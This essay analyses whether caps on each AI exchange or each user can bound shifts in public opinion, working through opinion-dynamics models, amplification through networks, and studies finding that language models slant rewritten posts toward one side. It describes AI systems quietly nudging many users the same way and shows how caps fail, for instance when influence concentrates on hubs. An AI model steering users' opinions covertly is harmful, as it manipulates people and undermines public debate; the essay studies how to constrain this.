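# Can limits on each exchange or each user keep an AI system from shifting public opinion?

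## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Public opinion on an issue is the pattern of views that a population holds about it. People form those views partly from news and experience and partly from each other. AI systems now play a part in both, since chatbots answer political questions and writing tools redraft the posts that people show their friends. A legislature, a regulator or a company may therefore want a collective constraint, which is a rule that an AI system must not move public opinion by more than some amount. The company that operates the system cannot enforce this constraint directly, because it controls only single exchanges between the system and a user. It has to turn the constraint into limits on exchanges or on users, and it needs to know when meeting each limit separately guarantees that the collective constraint is met.

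Suppose an assistant has four million users in a country of ten million adults. Whenever someone asks about nuclear power, its answer leans slightly in favour, and the user becomes slightly more favourable. The user doesn't notice, and a reviewer reading the conversation would find nothing wrong. But the effects don't cancel out across users, because every answer leans the same way. If the assistant leaned in favour or against at random, the effects would average out to almost nothing.

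In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that makes a user's post more emphatic, and ask what happens if the same model is "quietly nudging millions of users in the same direction". They had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the author's meaning. Most of the models' versions leaned systematically to one side. The researchers then used the measured lean in a mathematical model of a social network, and collective opinion shifted in that simulation. They did not observe the shift in a real population.

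Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, an argument against training AI on aggregated human preferences, warn that small nudges in each interaction "compound across the population". They support this only with an imagined 1% bias towards telling users what they want to hear and an analogy with social media and the mental health of adolescents. Nudges also don't compound just because there are many of them. If every conversation carries a 1% bias, the average conversation carries a 1% bias, whether there are a thousand or a billion. The shift in opinion can exceed the effect of a single nudge only if the same user comes back many times, people pass the nudge on to each other, or the system learns from opinions it has already moved.

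Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, are more careful, and present their scenarios as illustrations. Their firmest point is that a tester who finds no unacceptable answer in a sample of outputs has not shown that sustained use is safe. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual change in a user's beliefs leaves no such trace. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites some evidence, from Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), that AI tools can shift individuals' views on policy issues, even without their awareness.

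### The formal problem

Limiting shifts in opinion requires a scale to measure them. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the common ones, including yes or no, five-point survey answers, and the European Social Survey's 0-to-10 scale. Theoretical models with continuous opinions often use a range from 0 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly in favour), as do the examples below.

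Number the people in the population from 1 to n. In its simplest form the collective constraint sets a number D and requires that the AI system move the population's mean opinion by no more than D in either direction. An influence budget, or cap, is the most influence the system may have in one exchange, or on one user over a period. Write bᵢ for the cap on person i. The problem is then:

> Given D, find caps b₁, …, bₙ such that, whenever the direct effect on each person i is at most bᵢ, the total shift in mean opinion is at most D.

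Because of the word "whenever", the caps must work for every pattern of pushes they permit, including one in which every push points the same way and the strongest reach the people with the largest audiences. An operator who can promise only that the pushes will probably cancel out has not solved the problem.

Operators have a practical reason to want a solution, because they can log an exchange, test two versions of an answer on volunteers, and change the wording before the next user sees it. They can't do this with a conversation over dinner. The log contains only text, so an operator still has to estimate how much the text changed the reader's opinion, but it can at least run that experiment on its own product.

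A set of caps can fail in two ways. The first is that the assistant stays within every cap but the mean still moves by more than D. In the nuclear power example, suppose that D is 0.005 and that the assistant moves each of its four million users by 0.01 without breaking any cap. Averaged over ten million adults, the shift is 0.004, which is within the limit. If conversation among citizens then doubles that shift, the mean moves by 0.008, which exceeds D.

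Caps can also be so small that they make the system useless. Caps of zero keep the mean within any D, but they prevent the assistant from talking anyone out of a false rumour about a reactor accident. Li and colleagues note that people often seek advice because they want it to change their beliefs or actions, and that users can benefit from changing their views for good reasons. So the operator wants the largest caps that still keep the mean within D.

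### Direct, indirect and total effects

Statisticians call it interference when a treatment given to one person changes another person's outcome. Their terms for it, many of which come from vaccine research, also apply when an AI system talks to some members of a population who then talk to the rest.

- The direct effect is the change that an exchange causes in the person who took part in it, before anyone else reacts. Ann asks the assistant about nuclear power, and her opinion goes from 0.50 to 0.51.
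- The indirect effect is the change that reaches people through others whom the system influenced. Ben has never used the assistant, but he talks to Ann, and his opinion goes from 0.40 to 0.404.
- The total effect is the direct and indirect effects together, after everyone has reacted. Ben now argues with Ann a little less, and she ends at 0.512.
- The baseline is the set of opinions, or of AI outputs, against which one measures influence. If rising gas prices alone would have taken the country's mean from 0.50 to 0.53, and it reaches 0.55, the total effect is 0.02 and not 0.05.
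- Composition means inferring a guarantee about the whole from guarantees about its parts. "The assistant moved no user by more than 0.01, so the country moved by no more than 0.01" is an inference of this kind, and it can be false.

Published definitions vary, and some of the differences matter for caps. The definitions in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) are closest to those listed above. The paper defines the direct effect by comparing treatment with no treatment while a person's exposure to other people's treatment stays at zero. It defines the total effect by comparing a population in which everyone is treated with one in which nobody is. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) also compares these two populations.

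Hu, Li and Wager (2021) take a different approach in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*. They leave everyone else's treatment as the experiment assigned it, switch one person's treatment on and off, and record the change in that person (direct) and the summed change in all the others (indirect). Then they average each effect over the population. They prove that if independent coin flips decide who receives the treatment, the two averages add up to the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of receiving it, per unit of increase. A researcher can therefore learn about both effects from one experiment. But the sum measures the effect of a small change from present conditions, while a collective constraint covers the whole range from no AI to full use. The two measures agree if opinions respond in proportion to the influence on them, but they can differ greatly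 if the population has a tipping point, where a very small increase in influence causes a large collective change.

A message may also work better or worse on someone whose neighbour has heard it. Hu and colleagues give the example of a persuasion campaign in which each person has four possible outcomes, depending on whether that person received the message and whether a neighbour did. An operator that measures a direct effect of 0.01 in a pilot with a few scattered users therefore cannot be sure the figure will hold once their friends use the assistant too.

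The indirect effect can work against the direct effect, making the total effect smaller than the direct effect or even giving it the opposite sign. With opinions, this can happen if Ann's new enthusiasm puts Ben off, and Starnini and colleagues include such distancing among the basic mechanisms of opinion change. The direct effect can exceed the total effect in vaccination too. Many studies of COVID-19 vaccination estimated the deaths that vaccines prevented among the vaccinated and treated the number as a lower bound on all the deaths prevented. Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025) checked this with a simulated epidemic in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*. The bound held while vaccine efficacy, transmission and fatality stayed constant, but failed when transmission or fatality rose over time. (They call the population-wide result the "overall effect" and use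 "total effect" for a comparison between an unvaccinated person in one group and a vaccinated person in a group with a different vaccination rate.)

Tsirtsis and colleagues use two baselines. They compare the AI's edits with people's original opinions to get a one-off bias, and they compare the opinions people finally settle on with those the same network would have settled on without the AI. A collective constraint should use the second comparison, because people would have influenced each other anyway and the operator should answer only for the difference the AI makes.

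### Caps per exchange and caps per user

Even with a limit as small as 0.002 per exchange, a user who discusses a topic 200 times in a year could move by 0.4, almost half the scale, if the shifts last and simply add up. A limit of 0.02 per user per year rules that out.

Shifts from separate exchanges may not simply add up. Li and colleagues point out that a request can become more persuasive once trust has developed, and that repetition can make an answer seem more credible, which would make later exchanges shift opinion more. A later answer can also correct an earlier one. The exchanges' order matters as well as their number, so an operator that multiplies the per-exchange cap by the number of exchanges may get a figure that is too high or too low.

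The per-user cap is a closer control on what matters than the per-exchange cap, but it is harder to enforce. The operator has to link each person's conversations over months and track how much the assistant has already influenced them. Li and colleagues warn that such monitoring can require sensitive history and must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. The cap also doesn't limit the total influence on someone who has two accounts or uses two companies' assistants, because a separate cap applies to each.

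### If operators could cap the total effect

Suppose an operator could cap each person's total shift at b, including whatever reaches that person through friends. Then the mean opinion could not move by more than b, whatever the network looked like. The shift in the mean is the average of the individual shifts, and an average of numbers between −b and b also lies between −b and b. With unequal caps the bound is the average of the caps, so any set of caps that averages D or less would solve the problem. The spread would be safe too: the standard deviation of opinion could not change by more than b. (These bounds are derivations from elementary mathematics, the last from the triangle inequality, and not findings of the papers discussed here.)

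A small shift in mean opinion can change many votes. Suppose that 30% of the population stand at 0.49 on a referendum question, and that people vote yes above 0.5. Shifting each of that 30% by 0.02 changes their votes from no to yes but moves the population's mean by only 0.006. Preventing a mass shift in behaviour therefore requires a different collective constraint from preventing a drift in the mean.

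No operator can cap an assistant's total effects on opinion, because users go on to influence other people. The operator can soften what the assistant tells Ann, but not what Ann tells Ben, who is not a customer and appears in none of its logs. How far Ben's opinion moves depends on how many of his friends use the assistant, how much he trusts them and how firmly he held his view to begin with. Caps on direct effects therefore imply a limit on the average shift in opinion only when combined with an account of how people influence each other.

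### The averaging rule

In the simplest widely used model of opinion change, everyone at each step replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, usually including their own. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) recounts that the social psychologist French proposed an early version to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to sway the group. The statistician DeGroot later generalised it as a way for a panel of experts to reach a common estimate. In a well-connected group, this averaging typically ends in full agreement, which real societies seldom reach.

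Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, extended the rule by letting people's original opinions keep a pull on them throughout, and they recover DeGroot's version as a limiting case. Each person's new opinion is their stubbornness times their original opinion, plus the remaining weight times a weighted average of their neighbours' current opinions:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t)

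Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t and xᵢ(0) the original one. The stubbornness λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the person keeps on the original. The weights wᵢⱼ give the share of attention that i pays to each neighbour j, and for each person they sum to 1. If Ben starts at 0.3 with a stubbornness of 0.4, and his neighbours average 0.6, his next opinion is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. At the following step he again averages with 0.3, his starting point, and not with 0.48. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) interprets this anchor as the lasting effect of outside factors that influenced the group in the past. (It also uses λ for the opposite quantity, a person's susceptibility to others, so formulas from different papers need a second look.)

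Friedkin and Johnsen gave the whole group a single weight for social influence, but later versions, including the one Tsirtsis and colleagues use, let stubbornness differ from person to person. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments with people and real-world data that support the model. It is still a strong simplification, because Friedkin and Johnsen assume that a fixed set of causes fully determines opinions, that linear equations describe each step, and that the process continues until opinions stop changing. Under those assumptions, they can calculate the "total (i.e., direct and indirect)" effect of each member on every other member's final opinion. In some models of this kind, caps on the direct effects add up exactly.

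## Caps when opinions average over a network

Give everyone in the averaging rule the same stubbornness, s, and let an AI system push each person's opinion by at most b. How far the population moves then depends mainly on whether the push comes once or in every round of conversation. (The bounds and worked examples below are derivations from the averaging rule by elementary algebra, except where a named paper supplies them.)

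### A push that comes once

Suppose the assistant talks to everyone once, before a public debate begins, and shifts each person's original opinion by at most b. Ann, for example, enters the debate at 0.51 instead of 0.50. A person's gap is the difference between their opinion in this debate and their opinion in the same debate held without the assistant.

At the start no gap is larger than b. In each round Ann's new gap is s times the gap in her original opinion, plus 1 − s times an average of her neighbours' gaps. This is a weighted average of gaps no larger than b, so it is also no larger than b. The same holds for everyone else in every round. So nobody ends up more than b away from where they would have been, and the mean moves by at most b. An operator can therefore meet a collective constraint of D by setting b equal to D.

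The argument works on any network, even if some people are more stubborn than others. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, express the underlying fact in matrix form. Each person's final opinion is a weighted average of everybody's original opinions. The weights include both direct influence and influence through intermediaries, and they sum to 1. Conversation can therefore spread the effect of a push to other people, but it can't shift anyone's final opinion by more than the largest push to anyone's original opinion.

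The push lasts only if it changes Ann's original opinion. If the assistant changes only what she thinks today, and she keeps returning to her original opinion, the largest gap after each round is at most 1 − s times its previous size. With s = 0.1, less than a tenth of the gap remains after 22 rounds.

### A push that comes every round

An assistant that people consult every week is a different case. Let it add up to b to each person's opinion in every round, after they have averaged with their neighbours. The largest gap in the population, d, then obeys

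d(t+1) ≤ (1 − s) · d(t) + b

Starting from zero, the gap is at most b after one round, b + (1 − s)b after two, and so on. The terms form a geometric series:

b · [1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + …] = b/s

With s = 0.1 the ceiling is 10b. If everyone receives the full push in the same direction, everyone eventually moves by b/s, so no lower ceiling is possible. The amplification factor (the total shift in mean opinion divided by the average direct push) is 1/s in that case. With s = 0 nothing pulls people back, so the mean moves by b each round, or tb after t rounds, until opinions reach the end of the scale.

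This amplification comes from repeating the push every round, not from the network. If Ann had no friends, her new opinion each round would be the average of her original opinion, with weight s, and her current one, with weight 1 − s, plus the b that the assistant adds. She would still end up b/s from where she began. In a network, her friends' shifted opinions replace her own shifted opinion in the average, and the result is the same. The single push fits the same formula. Raising Ann's original opinion by b adds s·b to her opinion in every round, so the total shift is s·b/s, which equals b.

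The ceiling also depends on the original opinion staying fixed. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* notes that the fixed opinion in the model may come from media or other sources of communication. An assistant could be such a source. If it moved the opinion Ann returns to by b in every round, her shift would grow without limit however stubborn she was, because the opinion she returns to would keep moving.

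### Caps that differ from person to person

The averaging rule is linear, so the effects of separate pushes add up. Write uᵢ for the push on person i and aᵢ for that person's network weight, which is how far the population mean moves in the end when the system pushes that one person by one unit. Then

shift in the mean = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

No network weight is negative. The worst pattern that the caps allow is therefore the one in which every push goes the same way and every push is as large as its cap permits. This gives a complete answer to the formal problem: a set of caps is safe exactly when

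a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ ≤ D

In this model, caps keep the mean within D under every pattern of pushes they permit if and only if they satisfy the inequality.

For a single push to original opinions, person i's network weight equals what Friedkin and colleagues call influence centrality, which is the share that i's original opinion contributes to each group member's final opinion, averaged over the group. These weights sum to 1. For a push repeated every round, each weight is 1/s times as large, so the weights sum to 1/s. Equal caps of b then give a weighted sum of b/s, regardless of the network's shape.

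The network matters if people differ in stubbornness. The network weight for a repeated push is then a person's influence centrality divided by their own stubbornness. An operator who doesn't know the network can still set a safe equal cap of D times the stubbornness of the least stubborn person, but this cap may be far stricter than necessary.

### A hub and a hundred followers

The network matters a great deal when some people are pushed more than others. In a small example, one person, the hub, has 100 followers. The followers listen only to the hub, the hub listens equally to all of them, and everyone has a stubbornness of 0.1.

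Suppose the system pushes only the hub, by b in every round, and let H be the hub's final shift and F each follower's. The hub's final shift is 0.9 of the followers' average shift plus the push, so H = 0.9F + b. Each follower's is 0.9 of the hub's, so F = 0.9H. Substituting the second equation into the first gives H = 0.81H + b, so H = b/0.19, or about 5.26b, and F is about 4.74b. The mean over all 101 people is also about 4.74b. The other cases can be solved the same way.

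| Who receives a push of b each round | Total push per round | Final shift in the mean | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 101b | 10b | 10 |
| The 100 followers, but not the hub | 100b | 5.26b | 5.3 |
| The hub alone | b | 4.74b | 479 |
| One follower alone | b | 0.05b | 5.3 |

In a network of 101 people, pushing only the hub moves the mean opinion almost half as far as pushing everyone, because the hub's network weight is about 90 times a follower's.

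A limit on the total push is therefore much weaker than equal caps that add up to the same total. Under equal caps, the system may push the hub and each follower by b, which moves the mean by 10b. If the rule limits only the sum, to 101b, the system may apply all of it to the hub, and the formula gives a shift of 479b. A company might limit only the total without noticing, for instance by reporting the average influence per user, which is the same in both cases.

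An operator can also use the network weights to relax some caps. If the operator knows who the hub is and the assistant never discusses the topic with them, the followers' caps can rise from 0.1 of D to 0.19 of D, and the mean still stays within the limit.

### Setting the cap

If D is 2 points on a 100-point scale and s is 0.1, then with equal caps the bound b/s must not exceed 2, so the cap is 0.2 points per person per round. An experiment on voters may not be able to detect a push that small.

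The shift builds slowly. If every push reaches the cap, the mean opinion has moved 0.2 points after one round, 1.3 after ten and nearly 1.8 after twenty. An operator that ran a ten-round trial and assumed the effect had levelled off would underestimate the final shift by a third.

In the population with a hub, equal caps of 0.2 allow a total push of 20.2 points per round. Applying a twentieth of that to the hub alone moves the mean by 4.8 points, more than twice the limit.

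How well the cap works depends on how accurately the operator estimates s. If people's true stubbornness is 0.05, a cap of 0.2 lets the mean move by 4 points. The value of s also depends on how long a round lasts, which the model doesn't specify. Someone who gives their original opinion a weight of 0.1 each time they talk to friends is pulled back toward it more often if they talk daily than if they talk monthly. The operator therefore has to estimate s for rounds of the same length as those it uses to count pushes.

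### Pushes that divide people

A system can change people's opinions without changing the average, by pushing half the population one way and half the other. *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2020) studies an adversary who wants to do this. Its motivating example is a campaign in which bots take both sides of a dispute to sow discord. The paper is theoretical and has no data on real opinions.

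They start from a population in full agreement. The adversary shifts people's original opinions once, and the population then averages until opinions settle. A number R bounds the size of the whole push: the squares of the individual pushes may add up to at most R². If each of n people has a cap of b, the squares add up to at most nb², so equal caps correspond to R = b√n. (R alone permits more, since the adversary may also spend it all on a few people.)

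They measure the displacement of the final opinions in the same way as R measures the pushes, and find that the largest possible displacement is R on every network. The adversary achieves it by pushing everyone equally in the same direction, which leaves no differences for averaging to smooth out. This agrees with the bound for a single push derived above.

Gaitonde and colleagues measure disagreement by squaring the difference of opinion across each tie between two people, multiplying it by the strength of the tie, and adding up the results. This sum never exceeds R²/4. Strong ties shrink the differences the adversary creates, and weak ties leave them in place but add little to the sum, so disagreement is largest when ties are of intermediate strength.

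For polarization, meaning the sum of everyone's squared distance from the mean, the network matters more. The largest value that polarization and disagreement can reach together is

R² / (1 + μ₂)

where μ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records all the ties, called the graph Laplacian. (The paper writes λ₂, which is easy to confuse with λᵢ, the symbol for one person's stubbornness in the general averaging rule.) In plain words, μ₂ measures how hard it is to split the network in two. It is zero if the network consists of two parts with no ties between them, small if only a few weak ties join two large parts, and large if strong ties run in all directions.

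Suppose a network has two camps of equal size, and the system pushes everyone in one camp up by b and everyone in the other down by b. In the model of Gaitonde and colleagues, each person gives their own original opinion a weight of 1, and tie strengths are relative to that. If each person's ties to the other camp have a total strength of c, the averaging rule gives each person a final shift of b/(1 + 2c), up or down. Ties within a camp make no difference, since everyone there moves the same way. The network therefore damps the push least when the camps are most divided. Two thirds of the push disappears if c is 1, meaning the other camp counts for as much as a person's own original opinion, but only about 9% disappears if c is 0.05.

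An operator who wants to limit the spread of opinions can cap a single push at b for every person. If everyone starts in agreement, the same algebra shows that the standard deviation of final opinions is then at most b/(1 + μ₂). An operator who knows nothing about the network must assume that μ₂ is zero, which gives a bound of b.

The adversary's best strategy also depends on the kind of limit. If the limit applies to the sum of all the pushes, Gaitonde and colleagues prove that an adversary seeking disagreement does best by using the whole limit on one well-chosen person. If the same cap applies to each person separately, the adversary pushes everyone to the cap, some up and some down. The researchers know of no general formula for the worst split in that case, but they give an efficient method whose answer is within a factor of π/2 (about 1.57) of the worst. They also consider a defender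 with limited resources who can make some people harder to push than others, and show that the best allocation can be computed efficiently for many objectives. Giving different people different caps is a defence of this kind.

The danger of hubs doesn't show up in their model because it assumes that ties are mutual and equally strong in both directions. Under that assumption, a single push to someone's original opinion moves the population mean by the same amount whoever receives it. A hub with 100 strong mutual ties gives almost no weight to its own original opinion, so a push to that opinion barely changes the hub's current opinion. The hub in the earlier example gives its original opinion as much weight as its followers give theirs, which seems closer to a celebrity or a party leader. Even with mutual ties, a push to the hub's current opinion in every round would spread widely, since the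 followers keep hearing it.

The guarantee is weaker in another of their extensions, where people may form opinions in one network, such as a social media platform, and disagree in another, such as a neighbourhood. When the two networks differ, an adversary can usually create more disagreement than the single-network bound allows, because the conversations that bring opinions closer together no longer happen between the same pairs of people whose disagreement counts.

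Rácz and Rigobon (2022), in *Towards Consensus*, study how a planner could reduce polarization by changing the network. In several of the six real and artificial networks they examined, adding a small number of ties reduced polarization substantially, especially in networks with strong communities. They also object to adding polarization and disagreement into a single measure. Polarization grows with the number of people and disagreement with the number of ties, so in a dense network the sum is a poor measure of polarization.

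### How well the averaging rule describes people

All these guarantees assume that influence is linear, that the operator knows how stubborn people are, and that the network stays fixed. Researchers have tested the averaging rule more than most alternatives. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo as saying that no other framework of its kind has gone through a consistent series of experiments on people.

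In one such experiment, Friedkin and colleagues put students into 30 groups of four and gave each group 15 dilemmas to discuss. For each dilemma, the students stated how confident of success a person should be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. They recorded their opinions privately, talked until opinions settled, and recorded them again. Each student then divided 100 units among the group's members, including themselves, to show how much each had influenced them. The model predicted final opinions from the initial opinions and these weights alone, without fitting anything to the outcomes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual final opinions and 0.81 with the actual changes in opinion.

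This is good evidence that averaging describes a short discussion in a small group, but weaker evidence that an operator could use the rule to set caps. An operator needs the weights in advance, whereas the students reported theirs after the discussion, when they already knew how it had gone. The weights given to different people also changed from one dilemma to the next, and students who had been influential on earlier dilemmas became less open to influence on later ones.

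The students kept about 0.64 of the weight for themselves on average. If everyone in a national debate were that stubborn, the amplification factor would be 1.6 instead of 10, and the cap for a limit of 2 points would be 1.3 points per round instead of 0.2. But when the researchers added initial opinions to their statistical model alongside the prediction, the coefficient on initial opinions was negative. This suggests that the students held on to their first opinions less than their reports implied. An operator relying on such reports would set the cap too high.

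Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, tested an averaging model on data they had not used to fit it. In their online games, 861 people estimated the share of a colour or the number of objects in a picture, then revised their answers twice after seeing other people's. The model assumes that people move a certain fraction of the way towards the group mean. Using one typical set of fractions for everybody, its errors were 31% lower in the colour game and 18% lower in the counting game than those of a forecast that nobody would change their answer. The researchers attributed more than two thirds of the remaining error to unpredictability in people's revisions, which no model could remove.

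Most participants moved less than halfway to the mean. The model attributes this to the weight they gave their current answer, and it contains no stubbornness, which would be a continuing pull back to their original opinion. Someone who moves only a tenth of the way towards others in each round, but isn't pulled back to an original opinion, has an s of zero. A push of b in every round would eventually move a population of such people any distance. An operator therefore can't infer s from how slowly people change their minds. It would have to see whether they drift back after the pushing stops.

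There is also evidence against averaging. If people average, a neighbour whose opinion is twice as far from their own moves them twice as much. Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, find this implausible and propose that people instead move to the weighted median, the opinion with no more than half of the weight on either side. They compared the two rules on answers from the same kind of colour and counting games, played in groups of six. The median rule's typical error was 46% lower than the averaging rule's in the counting games and 50% lower in the colour games.

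That comparison sets the median against a crude form of averaging, in which people adopt the group mean outright. Mei and colleagues report that the median also did better than averaging models in which people keep some weight on their current or initial opinions. They add that the fitted weights changed over time and did not reflect lasting traits of the individuals. This may be the more serious finding for caps, because the operator needs to know s for longer than one experiment.

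Equal caps still work if people follow the median. Cheng and Mei (2026), in *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics*, prove that neither averaging nor taking the median can increase the largest difference between two sets of opinions, and that this also holds when some people average and others take the median. This is enough to show that a single push of at most b moves nobody by more than b, and that if people still give a weight of s to their original opinions, a repeated push moves nobody by more than b/s.

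Caps based on network weights no longer give a guarantee if people follow the median of their friends' opinions instead of the average. Suppose Ben gives Ann a weight of 0.4 and two other friends 0.3 each, and Ann's opinion lies between theirs. Under averaging, a small push to Ann moves Ben by 0.4 of its size. Under the median, Ben adopts Ann's opinion, so he moves by the full amount. If Ann then moves past one of the other two, he stops following her. Her network weight therefore depends on everyone else's opinions, and no fixed set of weights can account for that. An operator unsure which rule people follow has good reason to prefer equal caps, even though they may be stricter.

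Both rules assume that people never move away from an opinion they hear. If some do, the bounds can fail. Suppose Ann reacts against Ben by moving away from him by a tenth of the distance between them. If the system pushes Ann up by b and Ben down by b, the distance between them grows by 2b, and Ann ends up 1.2b above where she would have been, which is more than any single push. In the experiments that Starnini and colleagues review, people mostly kept their opinions or moved towards others. One follow-up study found weak evidence of movement away, and only where strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference. But a field experiment on Twitter found that conservatives could become more extreme after a bot showed them posts from the other side. Rácz and Rigobon call the evidence that people always move towards each other inconclusive and dependent on context.

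The tests also lasted only minutes or hours and involved groups of four or six people, often strangers with no prior commitment on the questions they answered. No one has measured s for a population of millions arguing about nuclear power for a year. In all of the tests, people saw or heard what the others really thought, which is no longer true once an AI system rewrites the messages between them.

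## AI that edits posts and the network that enlarges its bias

A writing tool can shift a debate without changing the mind of anyone who uses it. Ben writes a lukewarm post about nuclear power, clicks a button to improve it, and publishes a warmer version. His own opinion hasn't changed, but Ann reads the warmer version and averages it into hers. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied influence of this kind. (As before, bounds and worked numbers are derivations by elementary algebra unless a named paper supplies them.)

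### How far the models slant a post

The researchers used two public collections of human writing, one of single-sentence arguments from the web and one of Twitter posts, both of which label each text as for or against its topic. The nine models turned the arguments into posts and rewrote the tweets. For every text, each model answered three wordings of the request five times each.

The researchers built five classifiers for each topic to score a text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each classifier converts the text into a list of numbers, compares it with the averages for texts labelled "for" and "against", and returns its confidence that the text is in favour. Together, the five classified about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments correctly. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's.

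When Google's Gemma 3 12B rewrote tweets, it leaned towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Single edits could have large effects. When Llama 3.1 8B turned a wry feminist tweet into a proud declaration, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. The team's own summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that models tended to favour, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

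The main estimates leave out edits that reversed a post's position, because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. The paper reports these reversals separately. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of "against" texts that came out in favour, and the second is the percentage of "in favour" texts that came out against.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
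|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61 / 0 | 42 / 1 | 19 / 1 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57 / 6 | 37 / 4 | 15 / 1 |
| Gun control | 32 / 0 | 22 / 2 | 21 / 1 |
| Death penalty | 0 / 22 | 2 / 14 | 2 / 11 |
| Atheism | 1 / 19 | 2 / 11 | 4 / 2 |
| Donald Trump | 8 / 8 | 9 / 4 | 4 / 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the most recent of the nine models, flipped fewer posts than the other two in the table, but on most topics it still flipped one side's posts more often than the other's. Leaving out the flips can make a model look more even-handed than it is. Qwen3 8B showed little bias on tweets in the main estimates, except on feminism, yet it flipped 22% of the tweets that rejected climate change and 3% of those that acknowledged it. Some flips happened because a model missed sarcasm, as when one rewrote a mocking tweet with a hashtag about a climate hoax as an earnest warning about Arctic ice.

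The scores measure the classifiers' confidence, not the strength of the writer's feeling. A tool that only made posts clearer would push scores towards 0 for posts on one side of the debate and towards 1 for posts on the other. Greater clarity alone can't easily explain a lean in one direction, but it means a bias of 0.1 in these scores may not be a shift of 0.1 in the opinion a reader perceives.

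An operator can't reliably detect the bias by asking the model for its opinions, because models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the slant of their edits. On atheism, the stated opinions were favorable, but the edits tended to slant posts against it.

### The AI as an extra neighbour

In the simplest version of the model, the AI edits every post. If a person's opinion is x, their friends read

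mx + (1 − m)v

Here v is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral, and m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the author's opinion that the edit keeps. With m = 0.9 and v = 0.7, the edit moves a post that expresses 0.4 to 0.43 and leaves a post at 0.7 unchanged.

If everyone has stubbornness s = 0.1 and reads the edited posts, the averaging rule makes each new opinion 10% the person's original opinion, 81% their friends' real opinions and 9% v. The AI therefore acts like one more neighbour, whom everyone listens to and who never changes their mind. Tsirtsis and colleagues call it an "invisible neighbor".

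To find the amplification factor, they assume that everyone is equally stubborn and that each person receives as much attention in total as they give. Without the AI, the mean then stays at its original value, z₀. With the AI, the final mean z must satisfy

z = s·z₀ + (1 − s)·[mz + (1 − m)v]

Let B be the one-off bias, meaning the average change that the AI makes to posts that express people's original opinions. It equals (1 − m)(v − z₀). Subtracting z₀ from both sides gives

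z − z₀ = (1 − s)·[m(z − z₀) + B]

and solving for the shift gives

z − z₀ = B · (1 − s) / [s + (1 − s)(1 − m)]

The fraction that multiplies B is the amplification factor. With s = 0.1 and m = 0.9, it is 0.9/0.19, or about 4.7. With s = 0.3 and m = 0.8, it is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6.

A larger one-off bias can produce a smaller total shift. Suppose that mean opinion on nuclear power starts at 0.4 and v is 0.7. With a one-off bias of 0.03, the mean ends at about 0.54, past the midpoint. If the AI edits twice as strongly, the one-off bias is 0.06, but if people are also more stubborn, the mean ends just below 0.5.

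The factor falls below 1 when s is greater than m/(1 + m), which is about 0.47 for m = 0.9. If people keep at least half the weight on their original opinions, the network shrinks the bias whatever the value of m. The stubbornness that students reported in Friedkin and colleagues' experiment would give a factor of about 0.5 with m = 0.9.

These factors are smaller than the 1/s for a push repeated every round. An edit changes only what people hear from others, which has a weight of 1 − s in their next opinion. The edit's effect also shrinks as opinions approach v, and it can never move the mean past v.

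Even a tool that pulls every post towards the middle of the scale can move the mean. If opinion starts at 0.3 and v is 0.5, the one-off bias is upward, and with s = 0.1 and m = 0.9 the mean rises to about 0.39. Some evidence suggests that language models do pull texts towards the middle. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a language model raised the share of neutral essays by 68.9% relative to a group without one. An operator that checks only whether its tool favours a particular side could miss this effect, because the tool favours whichever side has fewer supporters.

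### Simulations on a Twitter network

Tsirtsis and colleagues then dropped the simplifying assumptions and ran simulations on a real Twitter network with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower ties. They replaced the straight line mx + (1 − m)v with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's actual edits on each topic. Randomly chosen adopters had the AI edit everything they posted, and the other users never used it. In the main runs, the average stubbornness was 0.3, 40% of users started with opinions around 0.75, and the rest started around 0.25. The researchers repeated each 100-round run 20 times.

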